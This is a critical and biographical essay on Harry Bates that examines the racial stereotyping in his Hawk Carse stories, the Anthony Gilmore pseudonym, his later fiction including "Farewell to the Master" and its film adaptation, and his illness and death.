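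The text supports them. Bates and Hall repeatedly call Ku Sui "the Eurasian", as though his ancestry were enough to explain him. When he finally appears in Gilmore's second story, he has saffron skin and slanting green eyes with "the soul of a tiger" in them, and he wears silk and perfume. When the two men face each other, Ku Sui is "the subtle perfumed poison" and Carse is "the cold, hard, honest rapier". Rogers approvingly described Carse as modelled on "the ideal Anglo-Saxon frontiersman". The contrast between the two men depends on race as much as on conduct.

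Friday is on the hero's side, and Bates and Hall give him more to do. He pilots the ship, fires its guns and joins a gunfight without hesitating, though outnumbered four to two. Carse would have died without him. Brown calls him loyal and intelligent, but is only partly right that the stories do not treat him as a lowly servant. In the first story Carse, who rescued Friday from a slave ship, is repeatedly called "his master" and scolds him for asking questions. Carse's nickname for him, "Eclipse", is a joke about his skin. Friday speaks in a thick minstrel-show dialect, and his rolling eyes are a running joke.

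The torture scene is the hardest to read now. A drunken crowd burns a Black man by torchlight for entertainment, at a time when mobs were still lynching Black Americans. The scene condemns the pirates, and Carse punishes them, but the narration describes Friday hopping "grotesquely" in pain, and earlier it treats his fear of Judd's hatred of Black people as a comic aside. Friday also delivers the story's anti-Chinese joke a few lines from the end, when he calls Ku Sui by a slur and Carse chuckles.

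### "Who is Anthony Gilmore?"

The series was a hit, and readers wanted to know who had written it. Forrest J. Ackerman, a leading fan, asked Gilmore for an autograph. According to Fancyclopedia 3's *Anthony Gilmore*, the reply said that Gilmore could not send one because he was two people, but it did not name them. From 1932 the fanzines were full of guesses. Bates remembered fans comparing word lengths and favourite words, and writing to famous authors, even H. G. Wells, to ask whether they had written the stories.

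"Hoy Ping Pong" (1938), a humorist who claimed to be a cousin of Carse's "Chinese villain", collected the results in a fanzine article. The suspects included Nat Schachner, S. P. Meek and the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. The fan Jack Darrow wrote to ten authors, accusing each of being Gilmore, and Victor Rousseau politely thanked him for the encouragement. In April 1932 Mortimer Weisinger guessed that Gilmore was Bates working with the pulp writer Arthur J. Burks. Bates denied it, which was literally true because his co-author was Hall, not Burks. The following year he said he would "speak only upon advice of my counsel".

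Bates later wrote that he was laughing the whole time. Fancyclopedia credits Julius Schwartz with identifying Bates and Hall as Gilmore in 1937. If so, Pong either had not heard or was pretending not to know for the sake of the joke when he concluded in 1938 that Gilmore was all of the suspects at once.

### *Space Hawk* and the critics

The publisher Greenberg brought out the series as a book, *Space Hawk*, in 1952, still under Gilmore's name. References disagree about its contents. The SF Encyclopedia includes "The Return of Hawk Carse" (1942), including in its entries on Bates and Hall. Rogers and Brown both explicitly leave that story out, and Brown had compared the book with the magazine versions and knew that some sources said otherwise. Rogers and Brown are almost certainly right that *Space Hawk* contains only the four stories of 1931 and 1932.

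Rogers also wrote that the text had not changed noticeably, but Brown found that someone had rewritten Friday's dialogue and cleaned up other language. Brown is more convincing because he gives specific differences. However, he also mentions a modern reprint from Wildside Press, and if he used that copy, some of the changes could have been made after 1952.

Reviewers enjoyed the book without respecting it. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, recommended it to connoisseurs of "prose so outrageously bad as to reach its own kind of greatness". P. Schuyler Miller, reviewing it in *Astounding*, found every cliché of the period and a hero "so bad that he was almost good".

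John W. Campbell, who had edited *Astounding* since the late 1930s, was blunter in his essay for Rogers's book. He used "Hawk Carse" as an example of a story that nobody could publish any more, saying it had terrible science, no characterisation and no moral shading. Campbell was defending his own magazine against nostalgia for the old one, so he had a reason to be harsh. But the characterisation he found missing was what Bates had set out to demonstrate. Rogers conceded the clichés but loved the stories for their colour and speed, and called them "the enduring symbol of the Clayton *Astounding*".

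It is hard to tell whether other writers followed Bates's example. Brown raised the question but could not answer it. The clearest imitation is *Space Vulture* (2008), a novel by Gary K. Wolf and John J. Myers written in homage to *Space Hawk*. The novel's website raises the question of whether J. K. Rowling had read about Carse too, since Harry Potter also has hair covering an old injury on his forehead.

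## Bates's own stories and later life, 1934–1981

Bates never edited another science fiction magazine after Clayton failed, but he kept writing. Apart from "The Return of Hawk Carse", he published eight known science fiction stories under his own name over the next twenty years.

| Date | Story | Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| April 1934 | "A Matter of Size" | *Astounding* |
| June 1935 | "Alas, All Thinking!" | *Astounding* |
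| July 1940 | "The Experiment of Dr. Sarconi" | *Thrilling Wonder Stories* |
| October 1940 | "Farewell to the Master" | *Astounding* |
| June 1941 | "A Matter of Speed" | *Astounding* |
| January 1942 | "The Mystery of the Blue God" | *Amazing* |
| May 1953 | "The Death of a Sensitive" | *Science-Fiction Plus* |
| December 1953 | "The Triggered Dimension" | *Science-Fiction Plus* |

### "A Matter of Size"

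Tremaine printed the first of these in the April 1934 issue of *Astounding*, thirteen months after Bates's last issue as editor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with the many stories of the time about very large or very small people.

Arthur Allison, an ethnologist, agrees to do unspecified work for a stranger he calls Jones and wakes up in a guarded room on another world. Jones's people have bald, bulging heads and hardly any jaw. The exception is a freckled girl named Miss CB-301, who looks like a woman from Earth and is ashamed of having five toes. She tells Allison that he has to marry one of them. He borrows her wrist device, a sort of portable television that can see through walls, and watches Jones wheel an unconscious man into a packed auditorium. Jones seats the man beside a local woman and throws a switch. The pair wake up and kiss passionately. The man looks exactly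 like Allison, and so does the next one. The girl admits that the machine makes people fall in love and that Allison's turn is coming, so he decides to fight his way out.

The capable hero, the prison and the briefly explained machines would have suited the Clayton *Astounding*. But Bates makes fun of his hero, who is secretly afraid of women and fends off the girl by promising, "asininely", to be her big brother. Jones has hired an expert on other peoples and turned him into the specimen. Allison reminds himself that first impressions of out-worlders are often wrong, although Bates does little with the thought here and plays the women's ugliness for laughs.

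### "Alas, All Thinking!"

Bates used the oversized heads again the following year, in a much grimmer story. *Episode 38.5 transcription* (2023), from Chrononauts, a podcast on early science fiction, covers the story scene by scene.

Charles Wayland is reporting to a National Lunacy Commission on his college friend Harlan T. Frick, a physicist with an IQ of 248 who gave up science two years ago to enjoy himself. Over one evening Frick tells Wayland and a chemist, Miles Matson, what happened. A young woman from about three million years in the future arrived in his laboratory in a time machine. He couldn't pronounce her name, so he called her Pearl. He showed her New York, where she would sit down to think whenever a question struck her, once in the middle of Macy's. In a passage on ITTDB, a database of time travel stories, she asks why everyone hurries, and why so few people are rich and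 so many poor. She was most interested in love.

She then took Frick to her own time. Only forty people were left, and the adults sat alone in metal boxes in a field. They had huge heads and withered bodies covered in dust, and they could neither see nor hear. They communicated by telepathy and did nothing but think. Pearl considered them the peak of human progress. She was different only because she was born early and missed some of the training the others received in the womb.

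Frick's visit wiped them out. Three young people came in while he was kissing Pearl and were so startled that they broke their own necks. He tampered with the incubators, and the infants died. Then he killed the elders one after another because he had decided to found a better race with Pearl. She wanted him to court her first, with songs that rhymed "love" with "above", and after two weeks she sent him away for a while because lovers in her reading did that. Instead of waiting, he skipped ahead in the time machine and found her, seventy years on, as motionless as the elders had been. At the end of the story he takes Wayland and Matson to see her and breaks her neck, and Matson blurts out in horror that she blinked.

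Clayton's printed requirements had included a hero and heroine readers could sympathise with. Bates has the hero murder the heroine, and the human race dies with her. He also seems to mock the stock ending in which a man and a woman restart humanity. The Chrononauts hosts suspect he had read too many of those as an editor.

Readers disagree about whether Bates was on Frick's side. The Chrononauts hosts think he meant Frick to be a monster, a man who kills people because they look and smell disgusting and do no work. They connect this with eugenics and with the Nazis, who were already in power, but they acknowledge that others have thought Frick was right. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Bates refers readers to its article on anti-intellectualism, presumably because of this story, which better fits the view that Bates sided with Frick.

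Bates gives the thinkers little dignity, and has one of them contemplating the metaphysics of a hole in the ground. Wayland recommends leaving Frick in peace, and nobody punishes him. But Frick is vain, impatient and destructive from the moment he reaches the future, and he repeatedly calls himself an ass. Matson's outburst matters most, because it makes the final killing the murder of a living woman rather than the disposal of a relic. Bates could well have thought the thinkers were a dreadful end for humanity and still have been appalled by Frick.

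### "Farewell to the Master"

Bates sold his best-known story, *Farewell to the Master*, to John W. Campbell, who had taken over *Astounding* from Tremaine. It opens in a new wing of the Smithsonian in Washington, where crowds queue to see a green metal ship and Gnut, an eight-foot robot apparently made of the same metal. Three months earlier the ship had appeared from nowhere on the grounds outside. After two days a godlike man stepped out, with the robot behind him, and introduced them as Klaatu and Gnut. A deranged man in a treetop, who believed the devil had come to kill everyone on Earth, shot Klaatu dead. Gnut has apparently not moved since, and scientists have treated him with acid, heat, electricity and rays to make sure that he never will.

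Cliff Sutherland, a freelance news photographer, compares two of his pictures and notices that Gnut's foot now covers a line on the floor. He hides in the museum that night to find out why. Gnut walks over, stares down at him and leaves him alone, then goes into the ship. Hours later a mockingbird sings in the dark building, though it is December, and drops dead. A gorilla bursts out of the ship, tears the museum's robot attendants from the floor and hurls them at Gnut, but it sickens and dies too. Gnut looks sad and carries the body inside tenderly. Cliff is so frightened that he forgets to use his camera and ends up with only two pictures, both of a doorway.

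The next night Cliff hears the museum's recorded lecture start inside the ship. The voice stammers, which it never does on the recording, and screams. Stillwell, the young man who recorded the lecture, staggers out, asks how he got there and dies. Gnut lays out his body with those of the bird, the gorilla and a second, identical Stillwell. Cliff sells the story for more than he has ever earned in a year, and the police put him in jail overnight. The real Stillwell then turns up alive.

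The government seals Gnut in a block of clear plastic. Gnut heats himself until the plastic melts, survives a shot from a tank and puts Cliff on his shoulders, which stops the army from firing again. He wades out to Klaatu's tomb and takes the film of Klaatu's arrival. Back at the museum, Cliff jumps into the ship after Gnut and watches him feed the film into a machine. A living Klaatu sits up in a coffin-like box.

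Klaatu explains that every body makes a characteristic sound, and that Gnut has been experimenting with a way to recreate the body from a recording of that sound. But the recordings have small flaws, so each copy dies within minutes, and Klaatu is dying too. Cliff suggests that Gnut could study the original recording equipment and cancel out its faults. Gnut, who has never spoken to him before, orders him in perfect English to fetch it.

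After Klaatu's death, Cliff brings the equipment and asks Gnut to tell his master, once he is alive again, that the killing was an accident and that all Earth is sorry. Gnut replies that Cliff misunderstands, and says, "I am the master." The ship then vanishes.

The science is as fanciful as anything in the Clayton issues, and Bates reused the idea in "The Return of Hawk Carse" less than two years later. He is also not entirely fair with the mystery, since Cliff remembers only near the end that a Smithsonian official had lost a briefcase of animal recordings on the day the wing opened. But the plot is nothing like "hero vs alien". The only villain is a madman who is gone before the story starts. Cliff brings a ray-gun on the second night but never fires it, and he helps Gnut with a good idea.

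### Who was the master?

Everyone on Earth assumes that Gnut belonged to Klaatu. Stillwell calls Klaatu the robot's master in his lecture, and so do the museum guard and Cliff. Humans' own robots are servants, and six of them stand along the museum wall to answer visitors' questions. At the tomb, Bates himself calls Klaatu Gnut's "beautiful and adored master", which either reflects Cliff's view or misleads the reader slightly.

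Bates hints at the truth before the last line. Klaatu says that Gnut is "unlike us" and has great powers, which groups Klaatu with the humans. When Klaatu mentions Earth's civilisation and Gnut's, Cliff politely adds "And yours", but Klaatu only repeats "And Gnut's". Gnut also thought of the experiments and carried them out with no one directing him.

The humans were wrong about who served whom, and Bates gives good reason to believe Gnut when he says he is in charge. Gnut's exact role is much less clear. He could be the ruler of Klaatu's people, Klaatu's owner or just the senior member of the expedition. He does not behave like a tyrant. His face twists as if in pain when Klaatu says he is dying, and he evidently lets Cliff stay when Klaatu raises a hand to stop him from hurrying Cliff out. Cliff brought up the word "master", and Gnut may have been using the nearest English word for something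 humans don't have.

That possibility fits the reading in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which treats the ending as a warning against interpreting nonhuman relationships in human terms. The warning applies equally to a reader who just reverses the roles of human master and robot slave.

Sara Light-Waller, writing for PulpFest, puts more weight on Cliff and Gnut and calls Klaatu "a very peripheral character", since he is dead for most of the story. This is a useful correction for readers who know the film first. Cliff's fear of Gnut gradually turns to trust, but he is still wrong about the most important thing, because he assumes that Klaatu is Gnut's master. Light-Waller also says the ending reveals why Gnut is so determined to revive Klaatu, which is harder to accept. The last line rules out a machine's loyalty to its owner, but Gnut might be acting from love, duty or a practical need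 for Klaatu, and he never says which.

### The film and the reprints

Twentieth Century Fox released *The Day the Earth Stood Still* in 1951, directed by Robert Wise from a screenplay by Edmund H. North. Wise and North kept the ship in Washington, the shooting of Klaatu soon after he steps out, and the giant robot who brings him back to life, now called Gort. In the film, though, Klaatu survives the first shooting, lives for a time among ordinary people, including a young boy, and delivers a warning about human violence. Bates's story has no such warning, as Light-Waller notes for PulpFest. Stillwell's lecture describes the murder as a lasting shame to the human race, but Gnut and Klaatu never threaten anyone.

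The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the film's loss of the twist regrettable. The film dropped the surprise but kept part of the idea. Klaatu explains that Gort belongs to a race of all-powerful robots, built to destroy any civilisation that takes war into space. Klaatu's own people presumably have to obey them too. North turned Bates's unexplained master into a policeman, which suited the Cold War but made the robot much less mysterious.

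Bates sold the film rights, but it is not clear for how much. The hosts of Chrononauts had the impression that he received little, but gave no figure. Other adaptations of the story include a 1973 Marvel comic that stayed closer to the original than the film did, a 1976 short novel by Arthur Tofte, and a 2008 remake of the film.

"Farewell to the Master" appeared in book form five years before the film, when Raymond J. Healy and J. Francis McComas included it in *Adventures in Time and Space* (1946), a 997-page Random House anthology. The anthology also included "A Matter of Size," according to Author Wars' *A Matter of Size*. McComas later made fun of *Space Hawk* in a review, but he evidently thought better of Bates's other work. "Farewell to the Master" appeared in at least five more anthologies between 1979 and 1994, two devoted to stories behind films and two to robots and other thinking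 machines. According to Telltale Books' *Farewell to the Master*, it was also a finalist for the 1941 Retro Hugo for best novelette, an award that fans vote on decades later for years that had no Hugos.

"Alas, All Thinking!" received less attention in later years, but it was reprinted in collections such as *Science Fiction of the Thirties*, which is listed in Author Wars' *Alas, All Thinking!*. The bibliography in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists no book of the stories Bates wrote alone, so new readers depended on anthologists to find them.

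### Moskowitz and *Science-Fiction Plus*

Bates published no science fiction for more than ten years after 1942, then sold his last two stories to a magazine owned by Hugo Gernsback. Gernsback had hired Sam Moskowitz, a fan historian, as its editor in October 1952. In *The First College-Level Course in Science Fiction*, Moskowitz (1996) calls one of the two, "The Death of a Sensitive", the best story he ran in the magazine's short life.

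One of the Chrononauts hosts describes the plot. A newspaper reporter visits a psychic who never leaves his shabby apartment, where cockroaches cover the floor. The psychic has laid planks so that he won't step on the insects. He shows the reporter a message they have written on the floor, "do not kill us", and he senses a larger message behind it that he can't quite receive. The host sees this as a continuation of "Alas, All Thinking!", except that this time the hideous creatures plead for their lives before anyone can act on disgust. The two stories are eighteen years apart, so it is only a guess that Bates had been brooding on the subject all that time. But he did return to it, since Klaatu's killer also shot a stranger he took for a devil.

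"The Triggered Dimension" caused more trouble. Moskowitz thought it effective but slow, and Gernsback wanted cuts. After an angry argument, Bates made them himself in the magazine's New York office, and Moskowitz was impressed by how neatly he removed surplus words without breaking the flow. Gernsback then insisted on also cutting a short scientific explanation because it slowed the story. This reversed the positions he and Bates had held in 1930 on story and scientific explanation.

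Bates took revenge on Moskowitz for supporting the cut. Moskowitz was teaching an evening course on science fiction at City College in New York, possibly the first such college course, and had booked Bates to speak on editing and revision on 30 November 1953. The plan was to give each student the printed magazine while Bates explained his changes from the corrected manuscript. Bates did not come, and when a student telephoned, he cheerfully said he was staying away on purpose. A college auditor was there to decide whether the course should continue, and only eleven students had come, one short of the minimum. Moskowitz had the manuscript, so he spent an hour and forty minutes explaining Bates's revisions himself. The auditor told him it was one of the most worthwhile classes he had sat through.

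Moskowitz told the story more than forty years later, and Bates left no known reply. Still, Moskowitz had little reason to exaggerate Bates's skill at revision when he was describing how badly Bates had treated him. His praise is some of the best evidence that Bates could do the kind of repair work he later described in "To Begin".

### Illness and last years

Arthritis ended Bates's career as a fiction writer. He had shown Moskowitz his swollen knuckles in 1953, and in a letter that year he described how hard it had become to write. In October 1960, a week before his sixtieth birthday, he wrote again that he was completely disabled and applying for early social security. He needed evidence that the disease was progressive and had stopped him earning money by writing. Moskowitz sent back the 1953 letter, still in its dated envelope, and Bates got his payments. At Christmas 1962 Bates sent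 him a card with the message "I ain't mad at you no more."

The illness explains why Bates published no new stories after 1953, but not necessarily the earlier gaps between stories. Moskowitz wrote that social security was Bates's only income for the next twenty years. This may be a slight exaggeration, since anthologies were still reprinting his stories, but by most accounts he was very poor.

Bates was still able to write "To Begin" for Rogers's book in 1964. In 1976, more than four decades after he had edited *Astounding*, he entered the First Fandom Hall of Fame, an honour given by an organisation of fans who had been active in the field's early years.

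Bates died in New York in 1981, but the month is uncertain. Chrononauts and some other references give September, whereas The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says only that his body was discovered in May. The May date is probably better, because it records a particular event and would explain why nobody can give the day he died.
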